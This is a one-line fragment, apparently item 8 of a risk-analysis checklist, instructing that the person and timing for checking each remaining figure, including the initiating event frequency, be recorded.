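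8. Record who will check each remaining number, including the initiating event frequency, and when.
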